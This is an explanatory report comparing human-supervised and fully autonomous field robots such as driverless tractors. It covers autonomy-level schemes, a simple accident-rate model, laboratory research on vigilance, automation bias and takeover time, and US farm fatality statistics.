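# Human supervision and full autonomy in field robots: what the accident evidence shows

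## What a person does when a field robot drives itself, and how the risks are compared

A field robot is a mobile machine that finds its own way over open ground, such as farmland, a building site or a mine, while doing a job there. *System-Level Testing and Evaluation Plan for Field Robots* (Norris and Patterson, 2019) uses a Carnegie Mellon University definition, which mainly requires the machine to navigate for itself in changing surroundings and to safeguard itself while doing non-repetitive work. A robot arm that welds car doors behind a fence meets neither condition. Firefighters, demolition crews and search-and-rescue teams have uses for field robots. Farm jobs include carrying loads, inspecting crops and animals, weeding and sowing, according to *Agricultural Robotics* (UK-RAS Network, 2018), a British white paper.

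The driverless tractor is probably the most familiar field robot that drives itself. In spring 2026 the Kentucky farmer Quint Pottinger planted an entire crop with one, using a retrofit kit that makes an ordinary tractor driverless. *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) describes his routine. At about 5:30 a.m. he sent a text message that woke the tractor's computer. By 6 a.m. he had checked the cameras and pressed go, and the tractor then planted corn on its own until around midnight. *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless* (Mark, 2026) describes a kit from the manufacturer Agco that plans and carries out a simple field task once the farmer supplies a map.

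The Bakus L, a vineyard robot made by the French firm Vitibot, had worked for a year at a winery in La Rioja by July 2026, stopping to recharge at the end of each day. Interempresas' *Vitibot abre camino a la viticultura robótica* describes it as the first autonomous vineyard robot in Spain. A mine haul truck, which carries ore and waste rock around an open pit, is far heavier. The driverless version shares roads with other machines and with people in light vehicles. One mine in Western Australia replaced its truck drivers with driverless trucks, and its figures are part of the evidence on how people affect the risk.

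All three machines can work with an empty cab or no cab, but a person still starts them, frees them when they get stuck and decides where they go. Whether that person makes accidents more or less frequent depends a good deal on what they do.

### The roles a person can have

The table runs from the most involved role to the least.

| Role | Where the person is | What the person does while the machine works | Can the machine hurt them? |
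|---|---|---|---|
| At the controls | In the cab, or at a distant desk | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Yes in the cab, no at the desk |
| Monitoring on board | In the cab | Watches the machine and steps in | Yes |
| Watching from the field edge | Within sight, on foot or in a parked vehicle | Watches, stops the machine, frees it | Yes, whenever they come near |
| Supervising remotely | Farm office or control room | Follows screens and alerts, often for several machines | No |
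| Answering occasional questions | Anywhere with a connection | Replies when the machine stops and sends an alert | Only if they go out to it |
| None | Elsewhere | Nothing | Only during refuelling, repair and the like |

In self-driving cars, a *safety driver* or *safety monitor* is the person inside whose job is to watch the vehicle and step in. In *remote driving*, a person at a distance steers, accelerates and brakes the machine directly. In *remote assistance*, a person at a distance answers a question or suggests a path, while the machine controls its own motion. A *supervisor* is anyone responsible for one or more field machines that drive themselves.

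*Human in the loop* means that a person must act, approve or stand ready to intervene while the machine works. *Full autonomy* means that no person drives or continuously watches the machine, though someone may answer its calls for help. Most machines sold as autonomous fall between the two. The sales vocabulary is loose. For example, the top category in tractor maker Case IH's *Five Categories of Automation for Agriculture*, "full autonomy", includes machines supervised remotely from the farm office. An industry speaker in Power & Motion's *The 5 Levels of Autonomy in Off-Highway Equipment* said a machine can do its job 95 to 97% of the time. The rest of the time, it stops and alerts the operator, who helps by remote control or climbs into the cab.

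Researchers have doubted that full autonomy is achievable on farms. *Cognitive factors that affect the adoption of autonomous agriculture* (2021) found no farm technology that worked without human intervention. *Coordinated Science Laboratory 70th Anniversary Symposium* (2022) records that the roboticist Katie Driggs-Campbell argued at the 2021 event that no robot operates alone. Driggs-Campbell thought one person might eventually supervise every robot on a farm, but that a farm with no human in the loop was very unlikely, because weather, crops, animals and patchy satellite positioning make fields so unpredictable. The Kentucky tractor suggests that the person's role has since shrunk considerably, though Pottinger still checked the cameras before each start and a driver still sat in the combine at harvest.

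Several groups have defined numbered levels of autonomy, but they disagree about what the levels should measure. AEM, a North American trade association of equipment manufacturers, defines six levels, 0 to 5, in *Levels of Autonomy for Non-Road Equipment* (2025), based mostly on how much attention the operator must give the machine. At level 3, the operator actively supervises, on board or off. At level 4, the operator supervises passively, and the machine stops or escalates when it meets an obstacle or a situation beyond its abilities. At level 5, the machine needs no supervision to finish the task. A sprayer that works by itself is at level 4, while one that also refills itself is at level 5, as is a driverless haul truck. Even at level 5, AEM notes, an operator can take control at any time.

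Driggs-Campbell, Girish Chowdhary and Chinmay Soman rate a field robot's autonomy by how long it goes between human interventions. No-Till Farmer's *Know What You Want When It Comes to Autonomy* describes their scale. At level 1, a person stays within sight of the robot and steps in about every five minutes. At level 2, the person must stay in the field but steps in only about once an hour. At level 3, the robot can go up to eight hours between interventions and one person can look after several robots, though someone may still have to swap batteries or rescue a stranded machine. At level 4, the robot can go up to three days between interventions, and nobody needs to be on site. A slide by Driggs-Campbell, Chowdhary and colleagues, in *Increasing the Level of Autonomy for Agricultural Robots*, labels the four levels hands off, eyes off, mind off and monitoring off.

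The two scales can place similar machines far apart. The Illinois researchers put full manual teleoperation, where a person drives from a distance, at level 0, while AEM gives remote excavator operation as an example of level 3. AEM may have in mind an excavator with some automatic functions, so the two ratings don't necessarily conflict. But moving the driver from the cab to an office only protects the driver; it doesn't make the machine any more independent.

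ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), the international standard for automated farm machines, deliberately uses no levels of automation, unlike the car industry's six-level scheme, because farm machines and their functions vary too much. It uses "autonomous" to describe functions rather than a category of machine. An autonomous function runs without operator interaction through the whole *operating cycle*, the complete set of tasks in a defined operation. A cultivator that finishes one field by itself, but that somebody drives by hand in other conditions, is semi-autonomous. Supplying information to help a machine past an exception also counts as operator interaction, so a tractor that halts and waits for a farmer's answer is not in autonomous mode at that moment.

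Who has to notice a problem matters more for accidents than any of the level numbers. A person watching the machine can, in principle, catch an error it has not detected, but someone who only answers alerts will miss it because the machine sends no alert. The 95 to 97% figure is therefore a poor measure of safety. It describes how often the machine keeps working and how often it stops, and a machine that has stopped in a field is usually not about to hit anyone. The danger is that it keeps driving after failing to detect a child in the crop or a ditch behind a bank.

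### When supervision lowers the accident rate

A short sum captures the trade. Suppose that a machine on its own makes m dangerous errors per 1,000 hours, where a dangerous error is one that ends in an accident unless somebody stops it. Without supervision the accident rate is simply m. Now add a person who catches a share p of those errors. The accidents left over number m(1 − p). But people make errors too. They take over from a machine that was doing fine and steer it into a ditch, or they restart it after a stop without checking what is behind it. Call the accidents that the person adds h, again per 1,000 hours. Then:

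supervised accident rate = m(1 − p) + h

Subtracting this from m leaves mp − h. So supervision helps only when mp exceeds h, that is, when the person prevents more accidents than they cause.

Two invented cases show how differently this can turn out. (The numbers are made up and describe no real machine.)

- **Invented case 1, a poor machine.** It makes 10 dangerous errors per 1,000 hours, the person catches 60% of them and adds 1 accident. The supervised rate is 10 × 0.4 + 1 = 5, against 10 unsupervised. Supervision halves the accidents.
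- **Invented case 2, a good machine.** It makes 1 dangerous error per 1,000 hours, the person catches 30% and again adds 1 accident. The supervised rate is 1 × 0.7 + 1 = 1.7, against 1 unsupervised. Supervision raises the accidents by 70%.

The catch rate p is lower in the second case because people tend to miss more failures as failures become rare, one of the difficulties discussed in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Supervision breaks even when p equals h divided by m, which is 10% for the poor machine and 100% for the good one. Even a supervisor who caught every failure would only match the good machine's unsupervised rate of 1 accident per 1,000 hours. Training the person to pay closer attention therefore can't make supervision worthwhile there, but reducing h would help.

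That depends partly on what the person can make the machine do. In an open field, a supervisor who can only press a stop button has few ways to cause an accident, far fewer than one who can steer remotely using a screen. Even stopping is riskier on a road, because other vehicles may hit the stopped one from behind. This is one reason to be careful about applying values of h from cars to tractors.

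The sum is similar to, but simpler than, a criterion in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) for deciding whether a person or an automatic system should detect failures. That criterion compares the expected value of each option, using its rates of misses and false alarms, the prior probability of a failure, and the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions. The simple version leaves out benefits and harms, so a crushed foot counts no more than a crushed fence post. It also ignores false alarms unless they lead to accidents. A farmer who needlessly stops the tractor twenty times a day loses work, which may matter a lot, but the accident rate does not change.

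It also assumes that m stays the same whether or not anyone is watching. This assumption could be wrong in either direction. An owner might send a supervised machine into harder ground, trusting the person to handle any problems, or a manufacturer might program the unsupervised version to stop at the slightest uncertainty.

The three quantities are hard to measure. The record of an unsupervised fleet gives m directly. The record of a supervised fleet gives only the total, m(1 − p) + h, and a count of interventions, so someone has to judge which interventions prevented an accident. Probably most of them did not. On the Illinois researchers' scale, a robot that needs help every eight hours needs it 125 times per 1,000 hours, and some of those interventions are for flat batteries or stranded robots. Research on farm machines offers little help with this problem. Illinois Extension's *Automated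 agricultural machinery requires new approaches to ensure safety* describes a review of more than 60 papers, most of them about how machines sense obstacles, with limited work on risk assessment or ergonomics.

The comparison should also include injuries to the person on board, since tractors roll over and people fall from cab steps. We write b for the number of these injuries per 1,000 hours. We can't simply add b to the formula above, because b counts injuries and the formula counts accidents, many of which hurt nobody.

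We can put both risks in the same unit by returning to invented case 1 and assuming that one accident in ten injures a bystander, a figure that is also invented. The unsupervised machine then injures 1 bystander per 1,000 hours and the supervised one 0.5. If the person watching sits in an office, b is zero and supervision halves the injuries. If the person sits in the cab and b is 0.7, total injuries come to 1.2, which is worse than no supervision, even though accidents have fallen by half. On-board supervision therefore has to prevent more accidents than remote supervision does to reduce total injuries. The risk of watching from the field edge falls somewhere between, since the watcher is safe only until they walk up to the machine. Even for an autonomous machine, b is not quite zero, because somebody still goes out to rescue it.

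### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of supervised and unsupervised machines must keep everything except the supervision the same, starting with task and place. On Pottinger's farm in 2026, the planting was driverless and the harvest was not, so comparing the farm's driverless accidents with its manned ones would mostly show the difference between planters and combines. Comparisons of self-driving cars have the same problem. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco as its human benchmark, and those drivers are younger than the overall driving population, more often male, and on the road for longer hours. Driverless cars that ran at night also met fewer other road users. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) cites a checklist for such studies, called RAVE, under which researchers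 should align crash outcomes with exposure and account for geography, road type and operating conditions.

The supervised and unsupervised fleets should also use the same machine. Companies tend to remove the person once they think the machine is good enough, so a supervised fleet may be running less reliable software than an unsupervised one. If the supervised fleet has more accidents, the likely reason is a higher m, and the comparison doesn't show whether the supervisors were helping.

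An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by *exposure*, which is the hours, miles or acres worked. Without knowing the exposure, we can't tell whether three accidents in a year is a good record or a bad one. A tractor that plants from 6 a.m. to midnight works 18 hours a day, so at the same hourly rate it will have nearly twice as many accidents per day as one whose driver stops after ten hours. The unit of exposure also matters when machines differ in size, as when Pottinger moved to a smaller tractor with an eight-row planter. If a small machine needs twice as many hours per acre as a large one and has the same accident rate per hour, it has twice as many accidents per acre. Accidents per hour is the natural measure of how well the machine behaves, but a farmer deciding how to plant a crop may be better served by accidents per acre.

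The strength of an accident-free record also depends on how many hours it covers. By a common statistical rule of thumb, after n hours without an accident, the upper limit on the true accident rate is about 3 divided by n, at 95% confidence. In an invented example, a tractor works 18 hours a day for 30 days, or 540 hours, without an accident. Its true rate could still be as high as about 5.6 per 1,000 hours, which is worse than the supervised machine's rate in invented case 1. One such season on one farm is therefore weak evidence of safety, and even a few dozen would provide little evidence about deaths, which are much rarer than accidents in general.

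A fair comparison of driverless and human-driven vehicles needs the same reporting rule for both, and usually doesn't have one. American regulators require companies to report self-driving car crashes far too minor for a police report, whereas the national figures for human drivers come from police reports. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, assembled 2,450 of the companies' crash reports and had a language model apply a written test of whether an ordinary driver would have had to call the police. The model classified only 26% as yes or maybe. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the companies' narratives often omit facts such as police attendance, but comparing the raw count with police data would still make driverless cars look much worse than they are. Farm data are likely to have a similar bias, because a driverless tractor can log every contact and emergency stop,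 while a driver who clips a gatepost may tell no one.

Whether a crash counts as driverless can depend on how the company fills in the form. Jang found that the robotaxi company Waymo entered "none" for the operator of its driverless cars, while its rival Cruise entered a remote operator. Counting only "none" as driverless gave 456 crashes for 2021 to 2024, all but one of them Waymo's. Including remote operators gave 576. An analyst who used the narrower definition without checking further would have mistaken data almost entirely from Waymo for data on driverless cars in general.

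Finally, injuries should be counted separately. An *incident* is any reported unwanted event, including those that hurt no one. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, while the injury rate includes only those in which somebody was hurt. A machine can therefore have a higher incident rate but a lower injury rate than another, for example if it bumps into more posts but never runs anyone over. Incident counts also depend on fleet operators' practices. In Jang's data, tow trucks removed the self-driving car alone in 791 crashes and the other vehicle in 159. The difference arises because fleet operators tow any car that cannot resume driving itself, damaged or not, rather than because the self-driving cars suffered worse damage.

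Injury counts have a complication too, which goes back to the person on board. Of the driverless crashes in Jang's study, 52.1% had nobody in the car, against 2.9% of the crashes with a person supervising. An empty car has fewer people in it to hurt. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes in one comparison and in 66% of human drivers' crashes, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. With only the occupied driverless cars, the injury share rose to 44% and the gap shrank to 21.8 points, so empty seats accounted for about 42% of the apparent advantage. (Cars carrying passengers may also run on different routes and at different times, so the correction isn't perfect.)

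That correction is needed to judge whether the machine drives better than a person, but it would distort an estimate of how many people get hurt, because leaving the cab empty does prevent injuries. On a farm, the person in the cab is often the only one anywhere near the tractor, so the empty cab could account for most of the injuries prevented.

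## Laboratory experiments on people who monitor automation

The catch rate p, the share of a machine's dangerous errors that a watching person stops, is much easier to measure in a laboratory than on a farm. Experimenters set up a task, make the automation fail at chosen moments, and count the failures each volunteer notices. Psychologists have done this since the 1940s. Some of their work is also relevant to h, the accidents that the person adds, because it shows how people respond to bad advice from a computer.

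### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for blips that marked German submarines. Although they were thoroughly trained and had every reason to try hard, they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter mainly about tank crews. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth published his results in 1948.

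Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face, one step per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or once per hundred steps, it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Noyes notes in a short history of the field that the participants were British military personnel.

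Detection dropped by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement*, and many later experiments have reproduced it, often with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, shows curves from three laboratories where about 30 signals appeared per hour. In one, detection fell from roughly 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and 120 minutes in the other.

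A catch rate of 50% would still be useful with a poor machine. In invented case 1, it would leave 6 accidents per 1,000 hours, against 10 without supervision. But Mackworth's participants had 36 skips an hour to find, while the good machine in invented case 2 makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours, which is 36,000 times rarer. Rarity lowers the catch rate. On the other hand, a tractor heading for a ditch is easier to notice than a skipped step because it is far more conspicuous and stays in view for longer. Rarity probably has the stronger effect, since a supervisor who has looked away will miss even a conspicuous error.

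Researchers still disagree about why detection falls. Watchers may lose *sensitivity*, becoming worse at telling a signal from a non-signal. Or they may shift their *criterion*, seeing as well as before but wanting to be surer before they report anything. Two teams applied this distinction in 1963 and reached opposite answers. The 2025 review adds that people may stop attending, by looking away or daydreaming, and that this is hard to distinguish from the other two explanations in the data.

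What a farm should do depends on the cause. If the watcher's criterion has shifted, telling them to stop the tractor whenever they are in doubt should raise p but also cause more needless stops. If the watcher has stopped looking, that instruction won't help, and something has to draw their attention back.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used Mackworth's finding in "Ironies of Automation", her 1983 paper about people who run automated industrial plants. Bainbridge argued roughly as follows:

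1. Engineers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable. But designers make errors too, and they leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate.
2. The operator's remaining job is mostly to watch the automation and take over when it fails.
3. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, in a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects back and forth. A formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced one.
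4. It also requires knowledge of what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must act immediately has very little to go on.
5. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual and has less.
6. Watching fails as well, because nobody can watch effectively for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks.
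7. The owner installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than a person. So the person can't check each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task."

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training that person.

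This argument rests on other people's studies, and some parts of it are stronger than others when applied to a field. Step 6 goes somewhat beyond the data, because people in the three laboratories above still caught at least half the signals after well over an hour. Step 7 depends on the computer being better at the particular decision. That may be true of steering a straight row, but a farmer can often recognize a dog at a glance, even if the software has classified it as dust.

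Steps 3 to 5 matter less where the person only has to stop the machine. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, unlike in an aircraft in flight, which a person or a system has to stabilise. A tractor in a field can usually be shut down simply and cheaply. The loss of skill matters again when the farmer has to drive the stopped machine off a slope, perhaps after hardly driving all season.

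Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. For example, a tractor's steering system might keep correcting for a failing part. The tractor would hold its line, and the person watching would see nothing wrong until the system could no longer correct enough. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously and monitor for unusual changes themselves.

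*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises the common tendency among safety engineers to treat variation in how people work as a liability to control. It argues that this variation is also an asset, and that few of the engineers' own remedies would work without it. On a farm, for example, a driver might slow down near a gate because the neighbour's children are on holiday, although no procedure mentions it.

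### Missing the failures of a machine that usually works

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an experiment on whether people become worse at catching automation's failures when its reliability stays constant. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel, while an automatic routine detected some of the system malfunctions. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for the others.

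After about 20 minutes, the people with constant automation were substantially worse at detecting its failures than the people with variable automation. Parasuraman and colleagues took this as evidence of *complacency*, meaning checking a machine less than its failure rate warrants because it usually works. The result does not quite establish complacency, because the experimenters counted detections, and a person with two other jobs may reasonably give less time to the gauges. It does show that the detection rate depends on how steadily the machine performs. A field robot that works the same way all day is closer to the constant condition.

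Probably the most useful finding for a farm is that participants in the comparison experiment detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether the automation was constant or variable. So people can catch automation failures if they have nothing else to do, at least over a couple of hours and at laboratory failure rates. Mackworth's watchers also had nothing else to do, and their performance still declined, perhaps because a skipped step is a much fainter signal. But a farmer who gives a driverless tractor undivided attention saves no labour. Farmers usually buy one so they can do something else in the meantime, and the participants missed failures when they had other tasks.

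Evidence is less consistent for partly automated cars, which steer and control their own speed but require the driver to keep watching the road. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road markedly more when the system was on, while others did not find such a clear pattern. Results on mental workload were also mixed, with some studies finding it about the same as in manual driving.

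### Following a computer's wrong advice

Most supervisors of field robots see the field through a screen that also shows the machine's alerts and suggestions. People can come to rely on these instead of checking for themselves, a tendency called *automation bias*. This can lead to *omission errors*, in which the person fails to act on a problem because the computer raised no alert, and *commission errors*, in which the person follows a wrong recommendation.

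Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended decisions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and people without it outperformed those who had it. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer's help, and the aided group's response rate was far lower than that of the students who relied on their instruments alone.

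In the sum, omission errors lower p and commission errors raise h. Suppose a tractor stops for a shape in its path and sends the farmer a picture with the suggested label "tall weed". If the farmer taps "continue" without looking carefully, the tractor drives on and may cause an accident. Without a supervisor, it would have stayed where it was.

The experiment does not show that alerts are harmful overall, because it compared people with and without an aid on a task small enough to manage unaided. Nobody can watch every camera on a tractor for 18 hours, so for most of that time nobody would notice a problem without an alert. The result is more worrying for someone who already watches the machine closely, because they may start to wait for alerts once they have them.

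### Taking over when the automation fails

A person who notices a failure may then have to do the machine's job, and people who are *out of the loop* no longer know enough about what the machine is doing to take over well. In the best-known experiment on this problem, from 1995, an expert system carried out a navigation task at several degrees of automation. When the expert system failed, people with poorer *situation awareness* (their grasp of what was going on around them) took longer to make decisions. How much control they had kept before the failure made a large difference. The experimenters attributed much of the problem to the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

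*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) suggests that the final decision is worth leaving to the person. It used a simulated combat flight to compare full automation with a partial version in which the computer found and identified the target but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Participants responded faster on a separate monitoring task with partial automation than with full. Tracking was worst when they did everything by hand, so some automation helped.

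In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments of this general kind. Jamieson and Skraaning called the selection criteria reasonable. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher degree meant that the computer did more of the work or handled later stages in the sequence from gathering information to acting on it. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (same order).

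| As the degree of automation rises | Experiments with data | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to improve routine work and worsen performance after a breakdown. The second result is weaker. Five of the nine experiments with data on breakdowns found that performance got worse with more automation, three found essentially no relation and one found an improvement. The 1995 navigation experiment was among the five, with a tau of −0.84.

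The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments where the computer's role went from analysing information to choosing an action. The averages were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. These results are the main statistical support for the common advice to leave some decisions to the person. However, the −0.90 appears to be based on two experiments, because the other four have no figure for performance after a breakdown. That average fits well with the weapon-release result, but a couple of new experiments could change it a lot.

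Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. A value of −0.34 means that people at higher degrees of automation tended to rank lower after a breakdown, but it would be the same whether they made 2% more errors or twice as many, so we can't use it as a value of p in the sum. And since breakdowns are rare, a large improvement in routine work could outweigh a large drop in performance after a breakdown. For a tractor, routine work includes not hitting things during the thousands of hours when nothing has broken.

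### How far the machine travels before a person takes over

Researchers who study self-driving cars measure *takeover time*, usually the time from a request to take over until the driver responds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies. People took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the car alerted them with sound or vibration rather than a visual signal or no signal. They took longer when they were using a handheld device or doing a visual task unrelated to driving. The safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had been looking at a phone. The paper found no consistent effect of age, which is mildly reassuring for farm robots because many farmers are old.

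The table gives the distance covered in 3 and 10 seconds, before any braking. The times illustrate a quick and a slow takeover, and the speeds are assumptions.

| Machine and speed | Distance in 3 seconds | Distance in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor planting at 8 km/h | 7 m | 22 m |
| Mine haul truck at 40 km/h | 33 m | 111 m |
| Car at 100 km/h | 83 m | 278 m |

The tractor's low speed gives its supervisor more time to react than the person in the car has, but this helps only if the hazard is some way off. If a child steps out of tall corn 5 metres ahead, the tractor will reach the child in a little over two seconds. A supervisor in a farm office is unlikely to stop it in time, even if they are looking at the right camera, and video delay leaves them even less time.

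Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers could take much longer than the mean to take over, and that collisions come from these outliers. The mean and the spread rise together, so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to produce some very slow ones. Their meta-analysis covered how long people took to take over, but not how well they then drove. A fast takeover may be a poor one, because drivers who have more time available usually respond more slowly and perform better.

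These times also assume that the machine alerts the supervisor, which it won't do for an error it hasn't detected. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that alerts reduced takeover time by 64.7%, while head-up displays, which project information into the driver's line of sight, reduced it by 14.8%. If a person needed 8 seconds without an alert (an invented figure), a 64.7% reduction would bring that down to 2.8 seconds. The planting tractor would then travel about 6 metres instead of 18, but only if it had detected the ditch and alerted the supervisor.

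### Remedies that researchers have tested

Rest has the clearest support. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break after the first half-hour fully restored performance. Much shorter interruptions may be enough. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment by the psychologist Jenkins in which people watched a similar clock while pressing a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, they detected fewer signals over time and responded to the flashes more slowly, but both declines were much smaller with a 30-second interruption every five minutes.

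A farm could therefore rotate two watchers every half-hour, but it would have to pay both of them to supervise a machine that replaced one worker. The 30-second interruption is much cheaper, although it leaves the tractor unwatched for a tenth of the time unless the tractor pauses too.

Telling people to pay attention works badly. Mackworth told one group that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should expect more signals then, but this made no difference. Waiting for a telephone message during the two-hour watch impaired another group's performance overall, but detection rose sharply when the call came with encouragement to try harder. The call was also an interruption, so the encouragement may have contributed little to the improvement. Feedback on performance also helped in Mackworth's experiments, as did amphetamines for a short while.

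Alarms work better when they use more than one sense. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect signals more reliably when they can both see and hear them, and when the signals are louder, brighter or longer. But Bainbridge warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. People with an aid may also stop checking for themselves, as in the Skitka experiment, so an alarm adds most where the supervisor wouldn't have been watching anyway.

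Giving people extra tasks while they monitor automation does not reliably keep them attentive. Plant managers have traditionally made operators write down readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Adding displays has had inconsistent effects. In one experiment, the performance of people monitoring three displays declined from the first signal. In others, people monitoring between 6 and 36 sources missed many signals throughout, but their performance barely declined over several hours. The evidence better supports leaving the person a decision that affects the outcome, as in the weapon-release experiment.

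Another option is to hand control back to the person from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that this can prevent complacency. The results of *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* are less encouraging. Thirty people monitored a gauge while doing a control task that was automated for 0, 20, 40, 60 or 100% of the time. The share of time under automation had little effect on their awareness or main-task performance compared with the type of automation, but it mattered more for workload and gauge monitoring. The two findings may be compatible, since gauge monitoring is a closer test of complacency, but they don't support handing back control as a general solution.

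On a real tractor, this remedy adds risks that are absent in a simulator. Each period of manual driving carries the ordinary human chance of an accident, and each handover can cause confusion about who is steering. The practice may raise p a little but also raise h, which is a bad trade if the machine is good. Practising on a simulator avoids these risks. Bainbridge thought a primitive one was enough for learning how a process behaves, though fast reactions need a realistic one.

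Training people with failures looks promising but needs more testing. People who first practise with frequent signals detect more of them later, even when signals become rare. In the car studies, people took over faster if they had already done so once. None of the 18 experiments in the Onnasch meta-analysis let people experience an automation failure during training, so its figures describe people whom a failure took more or less by surprise. Bainbridge advised against making the real system fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. On a tractor, it would also be dangerous. A simulated failure in the farmyard seems a sensible compromise, and it could be repeated each spring.

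### From a two-hour session to a working season

Of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, 14 used students, three used experts, and one used Air Force personnel who were new to the task. The trade-off looked similar for students and experts, but with only three expert studies, a fairly large difference could have gone unnoticed.

Farmers could catch more or fewer failures than students do in a simulator. They know which parts of the field are wet and what a tractor sounds like when something is wrong. They also have more at stake, because the machine is theirs and their child may be in the yard. But they may have been awake since five and have a combine to mend, whereas a student knows that an experimenter is watching and that the session will soon be over, which may make it easier to stay attentive.

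The bigger gap between these experiments and farm work is duration. Mackworth's longest watch lasted two hours, as did Parasuraman and colleagues' four sessions combined, whereas Pottinger's tractor planted for about 18 hours a day. Data that end at 120 minutes can't show whether detection later levels off, keeps falling or recovers after a break. Complacency could also build up over weeks, as a farmer sees the tractor finish field after field without trouble. A volunteer who meets several failures in an afternoon never develops that trust. A farmer's first dangerous failure may come in the third season, and the important measure is how often farmers catch that first failure.

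Short experiments can't show the loss of skill either, because most of the volunteers had no relevant skill to lose. Today's farmers learned to drive tractors by driving them, often for decades. Bainbridge worried that the first generation of people who monitored automated plants relied on skills from manual work that later generations would never acquire. If the same happens on farms, even a good record of human takeovers in the 2020s would be little evidence of how well people will take over in the 2040s.

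Takeover times measured in simulators are probably shorter than in real use, for similar reasons. People tend to take over faster and crash less in basic simulators with no other task than in more demanding experiments. Farm work can resemble the more demanding experiments, since a farmer may be on the phone when an alert arrives.

Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt that such experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and they would rather build knowledge by observing the complex systems themselves. Their doubt may be too pessimistic about the vigilance decrement, which has appeared in many different tasks, but it seems right about the size of p on a given farm, which can be measured only from records of working machines.

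## The accident record of driverless farm machines

The records of driverless farm machines are still too sparse to show how many accidents a supervisor prevents. The much fuller records of farming with drivers show which deaths driverless machines could prevent and what accident rate they have to beat.

### How people die on farms now

In 2024, 175 American farmers, ranchers and farm managers died at work, a rate of 19.4 per 100,000 full-time workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations*. The rate was 19.0 for most other farm workers and 3.3 for all American workers.

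The official categories only partly separate overturns, falls and run-overs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal occupational injuries by industry sectors and selected events or exposures, 2023* lists 448 deaths in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting combined. Transportation incidents, which include both tractors overturning in fields and fishing boats sinking, accounted for 194 of them. Contact incidents, in which something strikes, crushes or catches the worker, accounted for 153, and falls, slips and trips for 34.

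The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted work deaths involving tractors across all industries in *146 fatal work injuries involving tractors occurred in 2018* (2020). Of the 146 workers, 62 died in off-road vehicle incidents, 25 in road incidents, and 38 when an object or piece of equipment struck them. Even this breakdown does not list overturns or run-overs separately.

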